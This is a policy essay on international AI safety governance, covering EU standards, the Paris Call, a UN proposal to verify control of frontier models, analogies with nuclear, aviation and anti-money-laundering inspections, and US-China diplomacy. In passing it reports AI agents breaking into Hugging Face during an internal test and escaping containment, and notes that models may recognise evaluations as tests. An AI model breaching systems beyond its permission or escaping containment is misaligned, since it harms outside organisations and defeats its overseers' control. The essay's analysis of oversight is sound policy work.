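**The European Union** uses two of these routes. It asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write detailed standards for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the European Commission cited the delay as a reason to postpone companies' duties. CeSIA, a French AI safety non-profit, argues in *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* that the Commission is substantially loosening its AI rules in the name of simplification.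 Article 41 of the AI Act also lets the Commission deal with late standards by writing "common specifications" itself. A law that depends on a standard needs a fallback with a fixed date, so that delaying the standard doesn't delay the law.

Thirteen independent experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models, which was published in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers models that could pose a systemic risk. Signatories promise to test for four dangers in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also promise to bring in outside evaluators in most cases and to report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but has to show that it does in another way. According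 to CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures*, the Commission can order corrective measures and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. This is the strongest of the routes, but its main weakness is that only one jurisdiction backs it.

**The United States** relies more on voluntary guidance. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after about 18 months of public consultation, and companies well beyond the United States use it. NIST has also begun writing "zero drafts", early texts that it gives to standards committees to save them time. Fort reports that in 2024 NIST considered shared testing methods ready for standardisation but thought that techniques for explaining a model's decisions needed more research first. This order is sensible because a premature standard can lead everyone who follows it to repeat the same mistake.

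The ITU has nearly every government as a member, so it has a good claim to represent the world. However, Fort notes criticism that its procedures let through low-quality or politically motivated proposals, and that some large American companies have left. The ITU would be a poor place to agree on how to test AI models if the developers of those models don't take part.

Through its framework, the OECD asks developers to describe how they follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. It publishes the answers without auditing them. People writing a standard can use these answers to compare companies' accounts of their own testing, but two companies can both report "rigorous" tests and mean different things.

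Companies can move fastest when they act alone. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes shared practices. Leading developers also signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Developers know which tests are practical, but they have an interest in favoring tests that their own models pass.

### Which countries should write the standard?

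Fort compares three groups of countries that could write frontier safety standards with help from their national institutes. In the table, *responsiveness* means how quickly a group can write and revise a standard.

| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the United States, Britain and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
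| The United States and China, possibly with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42's worldwide membership | Low | High | Low | Common terms and technical compatibility |

The ratings are Fort's judgements, and some look generous. The Network closely resembles the first group, with Kenya added and without separate seats for Germany and Italy. It published its first guidance 20 months after its launch, which is faster than SC 42 but not fast compared with the pace of AI development. The second group gets a medium rating for legitimacy even though it could leave out most of the world. Fort reasons that standards backed by the two largest AI powers would probably spread anyway. But countries can adopt a rule because they have little choice and still think it unfair.

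Fort rates SC 42 low on expertise because national standards bodies are generalists that depend on outside advice, often from industry. The institutes could supply that advice instead. Fort also suggests that the smaller groups' standards could go to SC 42 afterwards, so the three models can work together. For test methods, the best plan seems to be for the Network to write and try out a method, and for SC 42 to then open it to everyone else.

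Fort assigns safety thresholds to the Seoul group because its members have similar attitudes to risk and could agree more easily. But a threshold set too high could also harm people in Brazil or Nigeria, whose governments would have had no say in it.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A law can require companies to follow a standard or, as in the EU, treat following it as evidence of compliance with the law. Once a standard has this legal role, its price becomes a public issue. ISO and IEC fund their work partly by selling standards, but in March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest required access to standards that form part of EU law. A body that wants governments to cite its AI standards should publish them for free.

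A health ministry could refuse to buy any model that lacks test results in the agreed format. It usually doesn't need a new law to do this, and a large buyer can change what a company offers all its customers. However, a developer can decline to bid rather than provide the results.

In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories because faulty electrical equipment was costing them money. AI insurers could likewise support standards by charging less to cover models that meet them. But unlike the fire insurers, who had many fires to learn from, they have few large claims and none for a catastrophe. A catastrophe could also cost more than an insurer could pay. Insurance is therefore better suited to everyday failures, such as an AI agent deleting a client's files.

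Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, governments should base their technical rules for products on international standards where suitable ones exist. A rule that follows such a standard is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily. This gives governments a reason to adopt a standard even if they have made no commitment to follow it.

Agreement among several countries is not enough to make a document an international standard. ISO/IEC list six principles that the WTO's members use to judge standards, including transparency, openness and consensus. In 2012 the WTO's appeal judges decided that a dolphin-protection scheme's definition of "dolphin-safe" tuna was not an international standard, because new countries could join the scheme only by invitation. The Network's methods would probably fail to qualify for the same reason, which is another argument for sending them to SC 42.

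It is also unclear how far the rules on products cover AI. A robot is a product, but a model that people use over the internet may count as a service, and WTO law on services gives international standards much less weight.

### Food standards and the beef hormone dispute

The Codex Alimentarius, or "food code", shows how a trade agreement can give voluntary standards legal weight. The FAO and WHO set up the Codex commission in the early 1960s to agree on food standards, and for three decades countries could ignore them with few consequences. In 1995 a new WTO agreement on food safety named Codex as a reference. Countries whose food rules matched Codex were then presumed to comply with the agreement, while countries with stricter rules had to justify them scientifically.

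The European Community had banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, including imports since 1989. An expert committee of the FAO and WHO judged residues of several of these hormones safe if farmers used the hormones properly. In July 1995 the Codex commission adopted standards for five of them by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. That majority would have fallen well short of the ISO and IEC thresholds for approving a standard.

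The United States and Canada took Europe to the WTO and won in 1998. The appeal judges confirmed that a government may choose a higher level of protection than the Codex limits provide, and may even rely on a minority of respected scientists. But it must have a risk assessment that supports its rule. Europe's studies mostly showed that hormones could cause cancer in general, and did not examine residues in meat from cattle treated to promote growth.

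Europe kept the ban. In 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to impose tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year, and Canada on C$11.3 million. Ten years later, Europe and the United States agreed on a compromise that let in more American beef from untreated cattle.

A government that banned a frontier model could face the same argument if its ban came under these rules. It would probably need tests of that model or very similar ones, not just general evidence that AI can be dangerous. That is a reason to give every country access to good evaluations before trade law gives the standards any force. A narrow vote would also be a bad way to adopt an AI standard, because those who voted against it would have little reason to respect it.

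Trade law is weaker now than in 1998. Since December 2019 the WTO has not had enough judges to hear appeals, so a government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It is the clearest promise so far by governments and developers together to agree on technical standards for frontier models. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three commitments:

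1. **A common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks.** Technical standards, tools and methods should keep pace with the models. They should focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on autonomous or misaligned models, including loss of control. The signatories recognise that the Network can help to make results comparable. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results.
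2. **Responsibility for everyone involved, according to their role.** Governments recognise the need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers will disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. They also acknowledge the danger of people stripping the safeguards from open models, and promise clear internal responsibilities with independent oversight.
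3. **Sharing information and early warnings.** The signatories want rapid alerts and a common way to classify serious incidents, and will explore whether they need a new mechanism for this. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list a day later added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies are on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Japanese company Sakana AI is only on the Canadian one. Four civil society groups also backed the Call, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

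The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did take part in the discussions. Without Google, the Call lacks one of the three leading American developers.

According to Stanciuc, CeSIA says the Call has no means of enforcement, and it contains no shared limits on risk. The group had already argued, in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, that voluntary principles end up abandoned, evaded or ignored. It wants governments to agree on red lines and have a body like the IAEA check compliance.

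The wording supports CeSIA's criticism. Signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so companies in a country without such standards have nothing to comply with. The promise on independent evaluation contains the word "appropriate" twice and must also fit existing practices. The text sets no deadline and assigns nobody to write the standards. The French and Dutch versions include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but it is missing from Canada's.

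Still, Codex standards were voluntary for three decades before trade law gave them legal weight, and by then they existed and people knew how to use them. The same could happen here if the signatories fill the repository and test the methods on real models. If the repository is still empty in 2027, CeSIA will have been right. Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 that year, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China.

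### Measuring a risk and accepting it

During the hormone dispute, one scientist estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that eating beef treated with oestrogen would cause perhaps one of those cases. The appeal judges gave this little weight because the scientist had not studied the question directly. Even with a perfect study, Europe would still have had to decide whether one case per million women was too many.

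The same division applies to AI. Suppose evaluators find that attackers break into water companies' networks in 1% of attempts without a certain model and in 3% with it. At 1,000 attempts a year, that means 20 more successful attacks. Scientists can check the tasks, narrow the margin of error and estimate how many attacks the model would help defenders to stop, but they can't say whether the model's benefits justify the remaining attacks. A country whose engineers can run the pumps by hand might accept the risk, while one whose pumps depend on software might not.

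The two questions can't be fully separated, because values also affect measurement. A stricter test misses fewer dangerous models but raises more false alarms, and someone has to choose the balance. In Codex, governments settle such choices as a matter of policy, in consultation with the experts, before the experts begin their work. An AI body could do the same. The experts would then know which mistake to avoid most, and governments couldn't change the rule after seeing a result they disliked.

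Developers now make most of these decisions. Even the EU code lets each signatory propose its own criteria for acceptable risk, though the signatory must justify them and the Commission can object. Developers should give evidence about what a limit would cost, but they shouldn't set it, because they get much of the profit while other people bear much of the risk. A panel of scientists shouldn't set it either. The *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, a call for governments to agree on red lines, has the support of 15 Nobel Prize and Turing Award winners. Their expertise is a good reason to take their warnings seriously, but it doesn't entitle them to decide for everyone else, and the call rightly leaves the agreement to governments.

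When harm stays within one country, its parliament, or a regulator that answers to parliament, should decide how much risk is acceptable. Britain's safety regulator, for example, has long treated a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public living near a hazardous site. When harm crosses borders, as with a pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down, governments should agree on a minimum level of protection and let any country go further. The affected countries, including those with no AI industry, need a vote on that minimum.

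Agreement on limits may take years. In the meantime, standards committees can require every test report to use the same format and units, so that any government can compare the result with its own limit.

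## Checking compliance through a new international institution

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider creating an institution that could help check how companies and states control frontier models. Finland and Norway led the appeal, which came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What the leaders asked for

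The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

1. Companies should write transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
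3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and consider a new institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The first signatories included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Others joined later, and published totals differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day after the launch. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, gives 22, which was the number of leaders at the launch, including two from Finland and one from the Commission. According to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), the Norwegian government's updated list had representatives of 26 countries, plus the Commission's president, by 25 September. France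 had joined two days earlier. The list did not include the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Italy or Poland.

The call is not binding, and its wording is vague. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres or just publishing a method for national regulators to use. The first request, that companies adopt mandatory tests, is also odd because only a government can make a test mandatory for all of them. The July attack happened during a test inside OpenAI, so testing before release would not have prevented it.

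Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, wants every country to require companies to get a licence before they develop or release a dangerous system. He also wants countries to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. The signatories could do much of this without a new institution, but each would need to know which companies had failed the safety requirements, and few can find that out alone.

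So far the follow-up has been modest. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 12 November, Norway and Britain agreed to explore sharing their methods for testing models. The statement creates no legal obligations.

### What scientists and companies proposed

Two days after the leaders' call, four speakers from research and industry briefed a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their proposals. Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, and secure channels for warning governments and operators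 of critical infrastructure about new vulnerabilities. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the target in July, suggested making developers share the full records of what their agents did.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the most about verification. He proposed systems that would let states assess frontier models and check whether others keep their commitments, along with common tests for misuse and loss of control. He also wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A convention that took effect in 1975 already bans these weapons, but it has no inspectors, and talks on adding some collapsed in 2001. A new ban would add little unless it came with the verification systems Amodei proposed.

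On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant incidents, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*. Developers would at first have to isolate such models from outside networks, under independent oversight. The scientists asked developers to start immediately, while governments worked on a formal system.

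Containment is a good subject for a first inspection because evaluators can check it directly. They can examine the network, try to reach the internet from inside it and read the logs. Judging whether a model is dangerous requires difficult tests, which the model may recognise as tests.

### Nuclear inspectors, aviation auditors and financial peers

The IAEA checks nuclear material. Nearly all countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to let it do so, and the work goes roughly as follows. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of its facilities. Inspectors then visit, count and weigh the material, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind. For each site they calculate:

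unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 40 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find only 107 kg, they need to explain the missing 3 kg, some of which may be measurement error. The agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough to make a bomb, and tries to detect a loss of that size in time for others to act.

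If the agency's 35-member board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea refused the inspectors access to two suspected waste sites, and the board reported it to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy, but governments could not agree on an effective response.

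Another problem with copying the IAEA is that the five countries the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons accept only the inspections they volunteer for. An AI agency on the same terms could require inspections of every country except those with the most capable models.

ICAO audits governments, not airlines. A state first answers several hundred questions about its aviation laws, staff, licences and inspections. Auditors then visit to check the answers. They give the state a score and ask for a plan to fix any problems they found. If they discover an immediate danger that the state does not quickly correct, ICAO warns all its members and then the public.

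The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground an aircraft, but national governments can. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, a state has to recognise another's aircraft certificates and pilot licences only if the rules they were issued under meet ICAO's minimum standards. In early 2015, ICAO's auditors found serious faults in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and ICAO published a warning about the faults in June. The United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017, after the Thai authority had re-examined the country's airlines.

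The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has countries evaluate each other's defences against money laundering. A country sends in its laws, and experts from other governments visit for two or three weeks to see whether banks, police and courts apply them. They grade the country against 40 recommendations and on 11 measures of whether its system works. All the members then discuss the experts' report. A country with poor grades usually has a year to improve before FATF decides whether to put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. FATF puts the worst cases on a "black list" and asks other countries to take measures against them.

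South Africa went through most of these steps. FATF published a critical evaluation in October 2021, put the country on the grey list in February 2023 with 22 tasks to complete, and removed it in October 2025. Being listed is expensive because foreign banks become more cautious. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimates that listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average.

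This gives FATF a lot of influence for an organisation without a treaty. However, this influence is easier to use against South Africa than against a great power. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on either list that year.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues combined features of ICAO and FATF in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify *jurisdictions*, meaning states and the rules they apply, and leave each state to regulate its own companies. It would work like this:

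1. Member states agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. Each state writes them into its laws and gives a regulator the staff and powers to enforce them.
3. The organisation audits the state and decides whether to certify it.
4. Certified states refuse to import goods from uncertified ones if AI contributed anywhere in the supply chain.
5. They may also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs for AI to uncertified states.

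The organisation could make the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A state that kept selling chips to an uncertified one would lose its own certificate, so states would find it harder to profit from others' restraint. The more large markets joined, the more trade a country would lose by staying out.

Under this scheme, foreign inspectors would not usually need to enter a company's laboratory. After the July attack, for instance, they would have asked whether the American regulator required developers to isolate their agents, whether it had checked, and what it did when the isolation failed. They could have answered much of that from the regulator's records. Companies would expose fewer trade secrets to outsiders, which would remove one of their main reasons to resist.

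The import ban looks like the weakest part. A German carmaker may buy a part from a Malaysian supplier whose designer briefly used an uncertified model, and no customs officer could tell. The chip controls are more practical because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. A narrower import rule could cover direct access to AI models but not anything made with them.

Auditors can also mistake good paperwork for good oversight. A regulator might have excellent rules and never enforce them against the country's largest company. FATF began grading results separately from laws for this reason, and an AI certifier should do so from the start. It could pick some of a regulator's past inspections at random and ask to see what the regulator found and what the company then changed.

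### From a test result to a decision

The leaders wanted states to meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, but they did not say what the threshold was or what the meeting would be for. Suppose the members of a new institution decide that a model crosses the threshold if, as an AI agent working alone with its safeguards off, it takes control of a realistic copy of a power company's network in at least six of 20 attempts.

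The threshold of six successes affects who gets called to a meeting. A model that succeeds half the time in the long run would reach six about 98% of the time, while one that succeeds a tenth of the time would reach it by luck about 1% of the time. For a model that succeeds 30% of the time, the chance is close to even, so evaluators should run more attempts when the result is near the threshold.

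A workable timetable might be:

| Time | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed points in training, and before wide use inside the company | Developer | Runs the test on isolated machines |
| Within a day of a result of six or more | Developer | Tells its national institute and the institution's duty officer, and keeps the model isolated |
| Within ten days | The national institute and one from another country | Each repeats the test and reads the records for cheating or faults |
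| The day they confirm the result | The institution's staff | Tell every member state in confidence, and send details of the flaws only to those who can fix them |
| Within three days after that | A council of about 15 member states | Hears the evaluators and the developer, then decides what should happen |
| Within a month | All members | Review the decision |

The founding agreement should list what the council may decide. The council could extend the isolation, ask the developer's government to delay the release until outsiders have tested the safeguards, arrange early access for the people who defend power networks, or decide that the existing precautions are enough. It would not give orders to the company, because only the company's government has the legal power to do that. If that government refused to act, the council could begin a review of its certification, and other states would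 then decide whether to restrict trade.

The council also needs a default for when it can't agree. Otherwise, a single powerful member could protect its own developer by prolonging the discussion. The isolation should therefore last 30 days automatically, unless the council votes to end it early. This would put the pressure to reach a decision on those who want the model released.

Each step could still fail. The developer might skip the test or run it badly, so the national institute needs the right to run its own tests without notice. The developer's government might keep the foreign institute away, as the United States did with Britain's for a few weeks in 2026, so that government has to grant access before there is a result to dispute. Some states might leak the message, but the harm would be limited if it named the threshold and the model without describing the method.

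The hardest case is a model that anyone can download. If it crosses the threshold after release, no one can isolate it, and the council can only help defenders prepare. The institution should expect this, because a capability that one developer reaches first may later appear in freely available models. In that case, the first alarm is mainly useful as a warning that power companies have little time to prepare.

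### Is software too hard to count?

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that software is harder to count than uranium. Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so no weighing or sealing will reveal the copy.

Inspectors could count chips instead. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and busy 40% of the time, can do this much computing in 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds):

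100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁶ operations

If the owner's records account for only half of that, inspectors can ask about the rest. This would help them find a large undeclared training run, but it would reveal little about a small one, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. It would not detect a stolen model either.

The objection is therefore right about the IAEA's method, but it applies much less to ICAO's and FATF's. Those two bodies check whether a government has proper rules and enforces them. That doesn't depend on an inventory, and an auditor can do it for software too.

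### Existing law, engineering failures and slow agencies

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters on 9 October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with risks from rogue AI systems. The EU has unusually strong powers over models on its own market, but an agent that escapes during a test in California can attack a European hospital even if it was never sold in Europe. CeSIA's *International Governance* adds that no country has a monopoly on developing AI, so strict rules in one leave developers free in others. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had signed the call to explore a new institution less than three weeks before Virkkunen's comments. The two positions are compatible if the AI Act is sufficient for Europe's part of the job. Under a certification scheme, the EU would probably be among the first to qualify.

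Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. He may well be right about the immediate causes, since the UN Panel also blamed poor basic security for the July attack. But aviation auditors look for engineering failures, and people can likewise support inspecting AI without believing that it threatens humanity.

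LeCun's view does affect what the institution should do first. If careless engineering is the whole problem, containment standards and a registry of incidents should be enough, and states would rarely need an emergency meeting. If more capable models are also becoming harder to contain, good engineering today may not be good enough next year, and the thresholds become much more important. The registry would help settle which is true by showing whether companies that follow the containment standards stop having incidents.

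**New agencies take years to develop.** President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it opened in 1957. ICAO's founding convention dates from 1944, but ICAO began compulsory safety audits of all members only in 1999. On either timetable, developers would release many generations of AI models before a treaty was in place. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Wyckoff (2025) thinks only networks of organisations can keep pace with AI, and would expand existing networks instead of centralising their work.

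FATF shows that an influential institution can start faster. The G7 countries set it up in July 1989 without a treaty, and it published its first 40 recommendations in April 1990. Much of the text for an AI equivalent already exists. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, by Finlay and the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora (2026), calls for the UN to build a common safety baseline from the OECD's principles, the G7's code of conduct, the promises companies made at Seoul in 2024, and ISO and NIST standards. It also calls for independent evaluators to test new systems against agreed thresholds before release.

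This suggests starting with the registry and the containment standard, then adding audits of national regulators, and introducing trade restrictions only once the audits have a record that governments trust. The 26 countries that signed in September could open a registry on their own. Most serious incidents would probably happen outside their borders, but they could legally require any developer that sells to their citizens to report its incidents, wherever they occur.

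## Working with or without the United States and China

The countries behind September's call could open an incident registry without waiting for the United States or China, but most frontier developers are in those two countries. According to UN Panel figures cited by Fudan University, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's top computing clusters and produced 59 notable models in 2025, more than half of the total. Anyone designing an international body therefore needs to know what each government objects to and what it already accepts.

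### What the United States rejects and accepts

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the US government rejects international control of AI. At the India summit in February 2026, he called for "real AI sovereignty" instead of global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). As the title suggests, the US plans for allies to gain this sovereignty with the help of American technology.

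On 19 November, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow anything to "control and stifle" AI. Reports differ on what else he ruled out. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist regulation", while Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he opposed "robust regulation". Only the first position would leave room for strict American rules.

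The United States has nevertheless stayed in the Network, which has no power over companies. When the Commerce Department reorganised its AI centre in 2025, it told the centre to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules and to secure American dominance of AI standards. Those aims give the United States good reason to take part when evaluators agree on methods, but it would probably leave if the Network started approving models.

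The United States has backed at least one kind of international check. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust.

At home, the administration relies on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and reports that legislation may follow. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre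 expansion* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) criticised the terms, summing them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord now has deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors will check. This order is awkward, but it gives the Network's American member a chance to propose the Network's test-report format for the standards. Other countries could then compare the results with their own.

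### What China supports

China wants the UN to be the main place for governing AI. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, it backed the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. President Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards at Shanghai's AI conference on 17 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The leaders of Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand attended, and *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) argues that China is filling a gap the United States left.

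China also has its own interests in international AI review. Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, where China often sides with the bloc of 134 developing countries. China's 2023 initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, which is partly a complaint about American chip controls. The initiative does not offer foreign evaluators access to unreleased Chinese models.

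In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. It would promote joint innovation, help poorer countries get AI, and align rules and standards. It was still a proposal when Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November. Chinese officials had left the details for talks with countries that wanted to join, including who would vote, who would pay and whether members could test one another's models. A government invited to join should check the charter for these three points first. If members could not test one another's models, the organisation might help them use AI but could not tell them much about its risks.

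*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing from the American think tank Brookings, describes the United States and China as moving apart. They disagree most about who should have authority. China wants countries to agree on rules through the UN, while the United States wants each country to decide for itself and companies to lead. Each also wants other countries to use its technology, which gives it a reason to distrust standards the other has shaped.

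### The official talks

Even so, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI during Xi's state visit to Washington in September and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical apart from the American use of "super intelligence". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

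Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be the closest they have come to joint scientific review.

The main result Bessent announced afterwards was about weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might break the first rule but not the second. EconoTimes reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific safety mechanism.

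Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The leaders met anyway, so the talks can continue despite at least some of the trade dispute. The next test is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again.

### Three designs

A new body could be open to every country, limited to willing ones, or just a technical channel between the two powers.

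| Design | What works without the two powers' consent | What doesn't | What might draw them in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal body, such as the UN Panel | Reviewing research, testing released models, recording incidents | Testing unreleased models or checking developers' conduct | For the United States, a body that can't make rules; for China, a UN mandate and help for developing countries |
| Club of willing states | Rules for models sold in members' markets, shared laboratories | Controlling how developers train models elsewhere | For the United States, one test that every member accepts; for China, clear rules that let any country join |
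| Two-power channel | Nothing, because both must take part | Warning other countries, unless the two powers agree to do so | Fear of an incident that either could mistake for an attack |

The universal body loses more evidence when the United States does not take part than when China does not. Many leading Chinese models are free to download, so evaluators in other countries can remove their safeguards, retrain them and repeat the tests without permission. The best American models run on their developers' computers, and the developers can refuse access or be told to refuse it by their government.

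A universal body could offer the United States thorough tests of Chinese models. Bessent says attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, so American officials would want to read the results. The body would have to test American models on sale just as carefully, or China could fairly accuse it of bias.

A club has more power over companies because it can set conditions for selling in its members' markets. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year there. A $5 million test would hardly matter, but a 30-day delay could cost up to $1.6 billion in sales (20 billion × 30 ÷ 365). The club should run its tests alongside the developer's own instead of afterwards. It should also accept an American or Chinese test that meets its standard, since a developer that needs only one test has a reason to support the club in its home country.

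The club's members would risk retaliation from the United States. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The club could reduce this risk by testing its own members' developers, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, under the same rules as American ones. Its members should also agree in advance how to respond if the United States punishes one of them.

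An incident channel between the United States and China could be the quickest arrangement to set up, but also the easiest to neglect. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. An AI channel should therefore connect technical staff who are always on duty rather than ministers, who may refuse calls during a dispute. It would also help to test the channel every hour, as operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow do.

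The best subjects to start with are probably those on which Chinese and American experts already agree. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an interview with a participant in seven years of unofficial talks, discusses shared concerns about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats.

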